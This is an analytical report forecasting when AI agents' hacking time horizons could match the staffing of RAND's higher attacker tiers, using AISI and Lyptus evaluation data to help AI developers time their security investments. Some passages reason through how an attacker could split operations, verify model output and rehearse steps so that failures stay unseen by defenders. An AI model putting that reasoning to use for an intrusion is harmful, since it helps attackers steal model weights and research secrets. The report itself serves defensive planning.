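# Forecasting when AI labor could replace the staff of higher-tier cyber attackers

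## Attacker tiers, AI labor and the parts of a forecast

Computer-security planners commonly rank attackers by the operations they can mount, from a lone amateur with a few free days to the intelligence service of a major state. Much of the difference between the ranks comes from staffing. A government can put a hundred specialists on one target for a year, which a criminal gang usually cannot do. AI systems have begun to do some of those specialists' work, and several forecasts now estimate when an actor with the resources of a small team could use AI to do as much work as a much larger one.

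There is decent evidence for the question's premise that a shortage of skilled labor holds attackers back, though other things do too. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling expert-level capacity among the reasons cyber operations have rarely had broad strategic effects. The other reasons are that attackers cannot confidently predict what their operations will do, and that complex classification structures get in their way. More labor would not obviously solve either problem. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a 2026 Just Security article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, attributes the decline in sophistication of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine within weeks of the invasion to a shortage of skilled operators. But the article also reports that the Russians had used up their initial technical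 resources, which makes the case weaker evidence about labor.

For a company that develops AI models, the date matters for two assets: model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do, and algorithmic insights, the secret research techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model outside the developer's monitoring.

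RAND suggested that the critical defenses against the strongest attackers might take five years to put in place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the RAND scheme from model weights to research secrets, also warns that hardened facilities and pipelines of cleared staff can take years to build. A company therefore has to decide on such defenses well before the attackers it fears are common. Some of those attackers may be groups it can safely discount today. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, members of the RAND team expect AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources.

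### RAND's five tiers

The RAND team, led by Sella Nevo, consulted experts to develop a scale that sorts operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The table summarizes the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

| Tier | Staff and skill | Duration | Budget, up to | Infrastructure at the start | Access and other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | No prior access |
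| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | No prior access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | No prior access for outside groups; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
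| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people from the same range of professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | State-level access developed over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

Each tier and its budget describe a single operation. A capable hacker group may run an OC3 operation against a carefully chosen target and OC2 operations against everyone else. The top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they rank highest. Each figure is the upper limit of a band, and RAND describes the tiers as thresholds on a continuum. An operation with thirty people is therefore in OC4 but well below its upper limit.

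Headcount is the same in OC1 and OC2, then grows tenfold with each tier. Budget per person also rises, from at most $100,000 in an OC4 operation to $1 million in an OC5 operation (own arithmetic from RAND's figures). Some of that increase pays for extra years of work, but it still suggests that headcount is a poor summary of the top tier. OC3 includes both insiders and criminal gangs, which RAND grouped because defending against either takes a comparable investment. But an insider such as a disgruntled researcher is dangerous because of their access, which AI labor does not supply.

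RAND pairs each tier with a security level. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, one at SL2 most opportunistic efforts by professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

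### Measuring AI labor

The expert-hour, one hour of work by a skilled human attacker, provides a common unit for comparing a model with a team. An AI system's labor equivalent is the number of expert-hours, or of experts, whose output it could match on stated tasks.

Counting a model's actions is an easy but misleading way to measure its work, because a long run may just mean the model is struggling. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent, meaning a model that works step by step with software tools, that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. According to the same study, repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

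Researchers therefore measure task length in human time. They estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, run the model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. That length is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself might need ten minutes or a whole night. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, notes that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

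A horizon's reliability is the success rate at which it is measured, usually 50% or 80%. This choice matters a lot when an attack requires several tasks in a row. Suppose it requires four, each exactly as long as the model's horizon. With one try per task, a model with 50% reliability completes all four in about 6% of attacks, compared with about 41% at 80% reliability and 81% at 95% (own arithmetic, treating the tasks as independent). Attackers can often try again, and three tries per task would raise the 50% model's success rate for the whole attack to about 59%. Each failure also gives the defender something to notice, which these success rates don't measure.

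A horizon also depends on the token budget, the amount of text that a model may process and produce in one attempt. Tokens are fragments of words, about four for every three words. A tight budget can make a model look weaker than it is, and a generous one costs more. The number of tokens used does not measure how hard the work was. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that runs on one test, Vending-Bench, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.

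Forecasters define the horizon in different ways. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, measures a task's length by the time a team of five top professionals would take, and requires the AI to succeed 50% of the time. An hour of the team's time can include five hours of expert work, so a "ten-hour horizon" is a stronger claim under this definition than under one based on a single person's time. Dean has a separate measure for replacing people, the "top-hacker-equivalent". It gives the size of the expert team that an AI could replace on 95% of tasks of a given length, provided that the AI works more cheaply or faster. This measure better matches what an attacker would want to know, because it requires a higher success rate and an advantage in cost or speed.

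### From a horizon to a date

Over the years for which measurements exist, the best horizon has grown roughly exponentially. It takes about the same time to go from one hour to two as from ten to twenty, and that time is the doubling time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives about seven months for the 50% horizon since 2019, an average that would hide any change of pace within the period. If the doubling time holds, the forecast is one line of arithmetic:

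months to crossing = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The log2 term is the number of doublings still needed. If the present horizon is 10 hours and the required horizon is 160 hours, the ratio is 16, which is four doublings (20, 40, 80, 160). At five months each, they take 20 months.

The crossing date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so an error in the threshold moves it relatively little. If the true requirement is 320 hours instead of 160, the crossing comes at month 25, only one doubling later. An error in the doubling time changes the date in proportion. At seven months per doubling, reaching 160 hours takes 28 months.

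*The Customer Is the Builder* applies the same method to general task horizons. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against model release dates, then extends the line to a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). A workyear is 250 times as long as a workday, or almost exactly eight doublings, which would take 40 months at the pace of the toy example (own arithmetic). The study resamples the models 10,000 times to get an error band. The band reflects variation across the selected models but not uncertainty about the test tasks, which is a serious omission if those tasks differ from the work of interest. The study also fits the trend to older models and compares the prediction with newer ones, but acknowledges that this check cannot establish the future path with certainty.

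Forecasts about teams are also difficult because a horizon measures the length of one task, whereas a team supplies a quantity of work, much of it in parallel. A thousand copies of a model with a one-hour horizon can quickly produce a thousand expert-hours of work if somebody can split the operation into one-hour tasks and combine the results. Just Security expects many instances running in parallel to do the work of an entire organization. Whether they can depends on how much of an attack can be split this way. The required horizon may therefore be far shorter than a tier's total hours, and anyone who converts tiers into hours has to choose which of the two to use.

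### What it means to cross a tier

The date the formula produces could mean that AI labor matches the tier's staff (ten, 100 or 1,000 people in RAND's table) or, more broadly, that the attacker can do everything the tier can do, which also takes infrastructure and access. These two milestones could be years apart.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone written at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), splits an attacker into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. (Time horizon here describes the attacker, not the length of AI tasks.) AI labor plausibly raises sophistication and knowledge, and perhaps organizational capacity. It does not come with attack infrastructure, money or the legal cover of a state.

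Even the narrow reading is hard to apply at OC4, where the 100 people include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. A model may draft the message used to approach an employee, but a person still has to enter the building. OC5 staff have knowledge that is years ahead of what is public, so an hour of their work is not equivalent to an hour of an ordinary expert's.

A published threshold can fall between these tiers. Just Security describes autonomous systems "at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and nation-state hackers", and its stated minimum is an operation that currently needs roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least $1 million. That minimum is above the top of OC3 but well below the top of OC4. A forecast of when AI will reach it is therefore not a forecast of when AI will match a full OC4 operation, although the phrase "nation-state"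 suggests otherwise.

It is also ambiguous whether a tier is a level of capability or a level of resources. If a gang of ten people with $1 million had AI systems that did the work of 90 more, it would move up to OC4 under the first reading, at least by staff. Under the second, it would still be at OC3, and OC3 operations would have become more dangerous. RAND's text fits both readings, since it bases the tiers on "resources and capabilities". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats OC3 as a level of resources. It models a small crime syndicate of about ten people and about $1 million that works mainly as an affiliate of a ransomware supplier, with its own attack infrastructure but no access to the victim. Holding the crew fixed lets the modelers examine what AI adds to its results.

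The choice affects what a company can conclude from its security level. RAND had experts score 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for how feasible they were at each tier. It then assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose tier scored above 1 for the method the defense counters. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so SL3 need not cover them. RAND warned that the scores reflected feasibility at the time and might change substantially.

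If tiers are levels of resources, AI makes those scores out of date, and SL3 will need some defenses that RAND listed under SL4. If tiers are levels of capability, RAND's lists can stay the same, but more groups will be able to beat a company at SL3. The gang of ten is equally dangerous under either definition. A security team that defines tiers by resources would report that its defenses no longer meet SL3, while one that defines them by capability would report that it now needs SL4.

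Forecast dates are easiest to compare if the tiers keep their 2024 meaning as levels of capability, measured against human teams. The threshold for each tier then stays the same even when intelligence agencies equip their own staff with AI. Under these definitions, the crossing date is the date at which AI labor matches a tier's staffing. A forecast has to treat infrastructure, access and legal cover separately.

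### The steps of a forecast

A complete forecast goes through eight steps, and the toy example can run through them.

1. Threshold: choose a tier, convert its work into a required horizon and fix the reliability. Here that is 160 hours.
2. Starting point: find the present horizon on hacking tasks, at the same reliability and with a known token budget. Here that is 10 hours.
3. Growth: choose a doubling time. Five months puts the crossing at month 20.
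4. Price: check that the attacker can pay. AI labor that costs $50 million per operation is of no use to a group with $1 million.
5. Access delay: add the time between the first appearance of the capability in some developer's model and its arrival in the attacker's hands. Six months would make it month 26.
6. Missing inputs: ask what the operation needs besides labor, and whether the attacker can get it at all.
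7. Date: combine the steps into a range, since every number above is uncertain.
8. Decision: subtract the build time, which is how long the company needs to reach the security level it wants.

The last step can reverse the impression left by the earlier ones. If the defenses take five years, as in RAND's example, a company that needs them by month 26 should have started 34 months ago. Dean modeled about 12 months for a top-priority government effort to take weight security from SL3 to SL5. At that pace, the company could wait about another 14 months. Both start dates are this report's own calculations.

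## How much work a higher-tier attack team does

A forecaster has to multiply each RAND tier's headcount by its duration to get expert-hours. RAND gives a definite duration only for OC4, which is one year. It gives "several months" for OC3 and "years" for OC5, which the table takes as four months and three years. The table also assumes that a full-time specialist works 2,000 hours a year. The hours and hourly budgets are this report's own calculations from RAND's upper limits.

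| Tier | Staffing | Expert-hours | Budget per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 people for four months | about 6,700 | $150 |
| OC4 | 100 people for one year | 200,000 | $50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people for three years | 6 million | $167 |

On these assumptions, each tier takes thirty times as much work as the one below it. If "several months" means three, the OC3 estimate falls to 5,000 hours at $200 each, and if it means six, the estimate rises to 10,000 hours at $100 each. An OC5 operation takes 4 million hours at $250 each if it lasts two years, or 10 million at $100 each if it lasts five. These differences don't change a forecast much, because doubling the total hours adds at most one doubling time.

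These totals are upper limits. A thirty-person OC4 operation takes only 60,000 hours over a year (own arithmetic), so AI labor could match the smaller operations in a tier well before it matches the largest.

### What the budgets imply

The hourly budgets look odd because an hour of OC4 work costs a third as much as an hour of OC3 work, although the OC4 team includes specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. At $50 an hour, each OC4 member has $100,000 for the year. If the budget includes salaries, that sum also has to cover equipment, travel and any software flaws the team buys. To illustrate how people estimate the cost of attacks, RAND mentions a price of $500,000 for a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. That would use up half of an OC3 group's budget.

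RAND does not say in its definitions whether the budgets include salaries. The budgets also leave out much of what a state has already paid for. RAND points out that state actors develop attack capabilities once and use them many times, so the marginal cost of an operation is much lower than its full cost. The $10 million for OC4 could be a reasonable estimate of that marginal cost but far too low for everything the operation relies on.

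The OC4 figures look more sensible in aggregate. RAND considers a hundred such operations a year within reach of the top cyber nations, and these would take 10,000 people and $1 billion (own arithmetic). Both totals are smaller than the national figures RAND cites, which are a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and more than 175,000 hackers in China, as implied by a statement from the FBI director.

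RAND defines each tier as "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of the stated size. The headcounts and budgets are all powers of ten, which is precise enough to distinguish a 7,000-hour operation from a 200,000-hour one, but dividing one rounded number by another does not give a reliable wage estimate. A comparison with the price of AI labor should therefore use the budget for the whole operation.

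### Total hours and the longest piece of work

A team of 100 people does 200,000 hours of work in a year, but no member works more than 2,000. A forecast that requires a 200,000-hour horizon for OC4 assumes that one system must carry out the whole operation as a single unbroken task, which the human team never does.

The mistake changes the forecast date substantially. The toy forecast starts from a 10-hour horizon that doubles every five months. The horizon reaches the original 160-hour requirement at month 20, a 2,000-hour requirement at month 38, and a 200,000-hour requirement at month 71.

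A forecast therefore needs both the total expert-hours and the length of the longest task that can't be split. Many copies of a model can supply the total in parallel, but only a model with a longer horizon can do the longest task. The table gives the total, one person's full share of the work as an upper limit on the longest task, and the number of copies needed to supply the total within the operation's duration. It assumes that the copies run day and night, work at human speed and waste nothing (own arithmetic).

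| Tier | Total work | One person's full share | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 6,700 hours | 670 hours | 2 to 3 |
| OC4 | 200,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 23 |
| OC5 | 6 million hours | 6,000 hours | 228 |

The number of AI copies needed is surprisingly small. Real copies would fail, repeat each other's work and need coordinating, but even allowing for ten times as many, OC4 would need only 230. If an attacker can pay for that many, the total amount of work is not the main obstacle, and the forecast depends on the longest piece of work that can't be split up.

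Splitting an operation into parts can raise a model's chance of completing it, if someone can check each part and restart it when it fails. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains why a model that can do an 8-hour task cannot necessarily do a 16-hour task, even one that looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. If the model has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. With a check after each day's work and up to three tries at each, the model would complete both about 77% of the time (own arithmetic, treating the tries as independent).

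Work divides well among copies of an AI when it has checkpoints where one copy can write down the result so far, test it and hand it to another. Searching a large body of code for flaws is a good candidate, since each copy can take a part. Working out how the pieces of an unfamiliar network depend on each other is harder to divide, because a discovery in the third week can change the meaning of a finding from the first.

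Horizon measurements provide little evidence about how much splitting tasks would help. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that these measurements never include the same task at several lengths. Models may fail on longer tasks because their errors accumulate, in which case checkpoints should help a lot. But longer tasks may also be harder for a model in ways that human time does not capture, in which case splitting them would help less. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on successively longer portions of the same task.

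One person's full share of the work is probably a loose upper limit on the length of a single piece. Members of a year-long operation go on leave and change jobs, so the team already has to rely on notes and briefings. The best candidate for a very long piece is running the operation, because the person in charge has to remember, for example, why the team rejected a plan in March when somebody suggests it again in October. Even that person works only 2,000 hours in the year and has colleagues and records to help.

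For OC4, a forecaster could defend any requirement from about 40 hours to 2,000 hours. The low end assumes that nearly all the work divides into week-long pieces. The range spans 5.6 doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes five months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, used one month of work in its projection, which is within the range.

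The gap between tiers also depends on whether work is measured by total hours or by one person's full share. OC5 requires thirty times as many total hours as OC4, or almost five doublings, but one person's full share is only three times as large, or 1.6 doublings. At five months per doubling, AI labor would match the two tiers about 25 months apart by the first measure and about eight months apart by the second (own arithmetic). If the second measure is closer to the truth, a company that sees AI labor match an OC4 team would have little time before AI labor also matched the headcount of an OC5 team, though not necessarily its expertise.

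### How long real intrusions take

Records of real intrusions might seem to offer a more direct measure of task length. IAPS collected these averages, mostly from the reports of security companies:

| Stage | Average elapsed time |
|---|---|
| From the first compromised machine to a second one (lateral movement) | about 48 minutes |
| From first access to an attempt, often successful, to take over the directory that controls the network's accounts (domain control) | about 11 hours |
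| From first access to confirmed theft of data | about 3 days |
| From first access to the launch of ransomware, which locks the victim's files for payment | about 4 days |
| Whole campaign, from preparation to discovery or exit | months to years |

These figures measure elapsed time, and the labor within that time could be almost any amount. A four-day attack takes 320 expert-hours if ten people work eight hours a day, but only eight if one person works two hours a day (own arithmetic). The figures therefore can't be treated as task lengths, and they don't show that a model with a horizon of a few days could carry out a ransomware attack from first access to the end.

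The shorter times also start only once an attacker controls a first machine. By then, somebody has chosen the target, studied it and built or bought the tools. IAPS notes that planning, reconnaissance and the development of exploits (programs that use software flaws) tend to take up most of a campaign. A 48-minute move between machines may depend on months of earlier work by people the attacker never met.

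The length of a whole campaign can overstate the labor involved, because a hidden program that sits idle for six months adds six months to the campaign but almost no work. IAPS estimates that the SolarWinds operation, in which intruders reached many organizations through a software supplier, lasted roughly nine to fifteen months, and that an earlier campaign, Operation Aurora, lasted about six.

The averages are also a poor guide to hardened targets because they come from ordinary victims, many of whom were easy to break into. They leave out attempts where the attacker gave up on a well-defended network before launching ransomware. IAPS expects operations against hardened networks to take substantially longer, and adds that state teams may move slowly to avoid being caught. There is hardly any public record of OC5 operations to average. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed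 said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

The stages are some evidence that an intrusion can be split into smaller tasks, because an attacker can usually tell when it has completed one, such as taking control of a second machine or obtaining the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe real campaigns as chains of several attack methods, used one after another or in parallel. This supports a required horizon well below the length of a campaign, but not any particular number.

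### Steps with only one chance

Checkpoints help only if the attacker can retry a failed step. IAPS gives two examples of steps that may not allow a retry: using an exploit against a hardened target, and taking data out without setting off an alarm. A failure at either could end the operation.

The reliability such a step needs depends on how many of them the operation contains and how much risk the attacker will accept:

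required reliability per step = (desired success rate for the operation)^(1 ÷ number of one-chance steps)

If an attack has five steps and the attacker gets only one try at each, a 50% chance of overall success requires about 87% reliability per step. An 80% chance requires about 96%, and a 90% chance about 98% (own arithmetic). A gang that can move on to another victim may accept a 50% chance, but an agency that wants one particular model's weights and would face diplomatic consequences if caught probably would not.

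A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Ord assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, he estimates that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

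The measured gap at 80% is somewhat larger than this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Its data were too limited to measure very high success rates, such as 95%, with confidence. The table extends METR's type of curve to such rates to show how many times longer the 50% horizon would have to be than a step that allows only one attempt. The figures are this report's own calculations, except for the range at 80%, which METR measured.

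| Reliability needed | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 times | 4 to 6 times (measured) |
| 90% | 7 times | 9 to 17 times |
| 99% | 70 times | 99 to 380 times |

A two-hour step that must succeed 99% of the time would require a 50% horizon of between 140 and 760 hours. The upper part of that range is well above the 167 hours in a working month. A short step that the attacker can try only once can therefore require a longer horizon than a month-long task that the attacker can repeat. However, the 99% row extrapolates far beyond the data, and the two models differ there by up to 2.4 doublings.

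Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Zhao quotes Ord's February 2026 conclusion that failure rates decline as a task goes on, but argues that horizon curves cannot establish this. A mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve, because runs on the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found no evidence of declining failure rates. For five leading models in METR's older data, the analysis suggested rising rates, under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

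Repeated runs of a model on the same task tend to agree, which is the more useful finding for an attacker. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the model always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller experiment, which ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35.

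That agent succeeded in about 20% of all runs. If every run had been an independent 20% chance, eight tries would have solved about 82% of the tasks at least once (own arithmetic), but they solved 35%. This result comes from a small model on coding tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often a leading model would succeed at hacking, but it shows how badly the independence assumption can overstate the value of retries.

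The previous section's estimate, that three tries at each of four tasks raise a 50% model's chance of completing all four from 6% to 59%, assumed that every try has an independent 50% chance of success. A model could also average 50% by always succeeding at 40% of tasks, always failing at another 40% and having an even chance at the rest. Three tries at each task would then raise its chance of completing all four only to about 11% (own arithmetic). The attacker would do better to change the method or the target than to repeat the same attempt. RAND also notes that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher when many operations take place.

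Consistency can also help the attacker. If the attacker can rehearse a step on a copy of the target's system, a success there is evidence that the model can do that particular step, which matters more than its average on tasks of the same length. In the coding experiment, one success on a task raised the chance that the next run would succeed from about 20% to about 73% (own arithmetic from the reported variation within tasks). That is still far from 99%, and a rehearsal is less informative if the copy differs from the real system.

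Checking the work before using it can close more of the gap. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and a check catches 90% of its failures and never rejects good work. About 91% of the work that passes will be good, and a second, equally strict and independent check would raise this to about 99% (own arithmetic). With such checks, the attacker can accept a less reliable model, as long as its failures happen where the defender cannot see them. If the same model does the work and the checking, it may miss the same errors both times.

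Many steps fall between a single chance and unlimited risk-free retries, because a failed attempt alerts the defender only some of the time. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each try and each failure has a 20% chance of ending the operation, it eventually succeeds about 83% of the time. That falls to 67% if each failure has a 50% chance of ending the operation, and to 50% if the first failure always ends it (own arithmetic, again treating the tries as independent). A company's ability to detect failed attempts therefore affects how long a horizon its attackers need.

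## How long a hacking task AI can complete, and how fast that grows

An OC4 operation might require a horizon of 40 to 2,000 hours. To estimate when models will reach it, a forecaster also needs to know their current horizon on hacking tasks and how fast it is growing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, have each published a series of these measurements. AISI puts the recent doubling time at 4.7 months, and Lyptus puts it at 5.7. The current horizon is harder to establish, because the best models of 2026 solve nearly everything in AISI's test.

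### From test tasks to a doubling time

Building a series takes five steps.

1. Collect hacking tasks and find out how long each one takes a skilled person. Researchers time experts where they can, and otherwise ask experts for an estimate.
2. Run each model on every task, ideally several times, with a fixed token budget.
3. For each model, fit a curve of success rate against task length in human time.
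4. Read off the task length at which the curve passes 50% or 80%.
5. Take the models that were among the best when they came out, often only a few, plot their horizons against their release dates and fit an exponential, which gives the doubling time.

For the third step, METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^s)

The exponent s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1 and the 50% horizon is four hours, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks (own arithmetic), so its 80% horizon is one hour. If s were about 0.77 instead, the 80% horizon would be 40 minutes. These two values of s match the ends of the range METR measured, in which the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

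If s is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, so a forecaster can apply a doubling time measured at one reliability to the other. AISI's first estimate of the doubling time fits this assumption, because it was eight months at both reliabilities. But s could still differ for later models.

Errors in the human times can distort both the horizons and their growth rate. If every task's time is double what it should be, every horizon is also double, but the doubling time is still correct. If only the long tasks have inflated times, the growth rate is wrong too. A horizon that really rises from 15 minutes to four hours in 20 months doubles every five months. If the researchers believe the four-hour tasks take eight hours, they will report a doubling time of four months (own arithmetic). Long tasks are the most likely to have inaccurate times, because paying several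 experts to spend a full day or more on each is expensive.

### AISI's measurements

In the tasks AISI describes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. The tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

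In this setup, AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the test. AISI acknowledges that the test tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly while easily completing others that people find hard.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) emerged. At the newer rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier one (own arithmetic).

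To check whether the faster estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also recalculated each model's horizon on 1,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs, to see how much the horizon depended on which ones were in the data. Neither check can measure how models would do on kinds of task that the test does not contain.

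Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, it would have reached about 45 minutes by April 2026 and eight hours only in August 2027 (own rough arithmetic). But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. AISI later described the April 2026 results as some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

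AISI did not claim that the trend had sped up, which seems right. Two models that appeared at about the same time could reflect a one-off jump, after which growth continues at the old pace from a higher level, or the start of faster growth. Distinguishing these possibilities requires later models and a test hard enough to measure them.

### Why the test stopped giving an upper limit

The longest task in AISI's test takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. Almost everything the test can show about the newest models depends on those six.

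Six tasks are too few to establish an 80% horizon with much confidence. A model that could solve 80% of all tasks of eight to twelve hours would have a 26% chance of solving all six if AISI picked them at random, and a model that could solve only 61% would still have a 5% chance (own arithmetic). Running each task more often hardly helps, since a model's repeated runs on one task tend to have the same result. The results are better evidence about the 50% horizon, because a model that could solve only half of such tasks would solve all six less than 2% of the time. A 50% horizon below eight hours therefore looks very unlikely for Mythos Preview.

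The test provides even less information about how much longer the horizon could be, because only failures show where the fitted curve falls. If s is 1 and each of the six tasks takes ten hours, a model with a 50% horizon of 100 hours (less than three working weeks) would solve all six about 56% of the time. A model with a horizon of 10,000 hours (five working years) would almost always solve them (own arithmetic). A perfect score is therefore compatible with either horizon.

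Researchers call a test saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the newest models have very wide error bands in AISI's chart for this reason. AISI could calculate horizons for these models only with the token limit, because without it they succeeded too often. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported the problem in May, so the series has had no meaningful upper bound since the spring of 2026.

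### Lyptus's measurements

Lyptus applied METR's method to 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found that the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds. By early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

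The choice between these two growth rates matters more than most details of the method. Over two years, the horizon grows 5.5-fold at the slower rate and more than 18-fold at the faster one (own arithmetic). The recent rate is the more natural choice for forecasting the next few years because it describes the kind of model companies now build. But it covers a shorter period, so a couple of unusually good or bad models can change the slope. A forecaster who expects progress to slow has some reason to give weight to the longer record.

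The study grew out of a software engineer's self-funded project in 2025, which ran each model once per task and estimated most of the human completion times with AI help. That project found a doubling time of about five months since 2019. Lyptus used the same general method and included data from 2026, when growth was faster, yet its doubling time since 2019 is nearly twice as long. Better human completion times and a different set of tasks can evidently change the result a lot.

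Joining the two sets of results into one series would also be a mistake. The 2025 project estimated the best 50% horizon at six minutes in mid-2025. Reaching about three hours by February 2026 would mean a doubling every seven weeks (own arithmetic), a rate neither project found.

Much of the gap between AISI's horizon (16 minutes) and Lyptus's (three hours) comes from differences in reliability level and date. If METR's ratio of four to six between 50% and 80% horizons holds for hacking, Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes. Five months of growth at AISI's rate would raise that to between 2.2 and 3.3 hours by February 2026 (own arithmetic), and Lyptus measured a little over three. This rough agreement just before the April jump is reassuring, though some of it may be luck, since the ratio comes from software tasks and the two groups used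 different hacking tasks.

### How much the token budget changes the horizon

Lyptus also tested GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million tokens instead of two million, and its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings. At Lyptus's recent growth rate, the same improvement from better models would take ten months (own arithmetic). A forecaster who compares horizons measured with different token budgets could therefore be wrong by most of a year.

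The true effect of the larger token budget may be smaller than the measured one. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to runs that had failed. Those tasks therefore got a second try as well as more tokens, while any lucky successes from the first round still counted. If the second try had an independent chance of success, retrying with the old budget would have raised the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours (own arithmetic, with s at 1). Retrying probably contributed much less than that, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. To separate the two effects, Lyptus would have to run every task from the start with each budget.

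AISI has cleaner evidence that the token budget matters. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt without that limit. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber range tests and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

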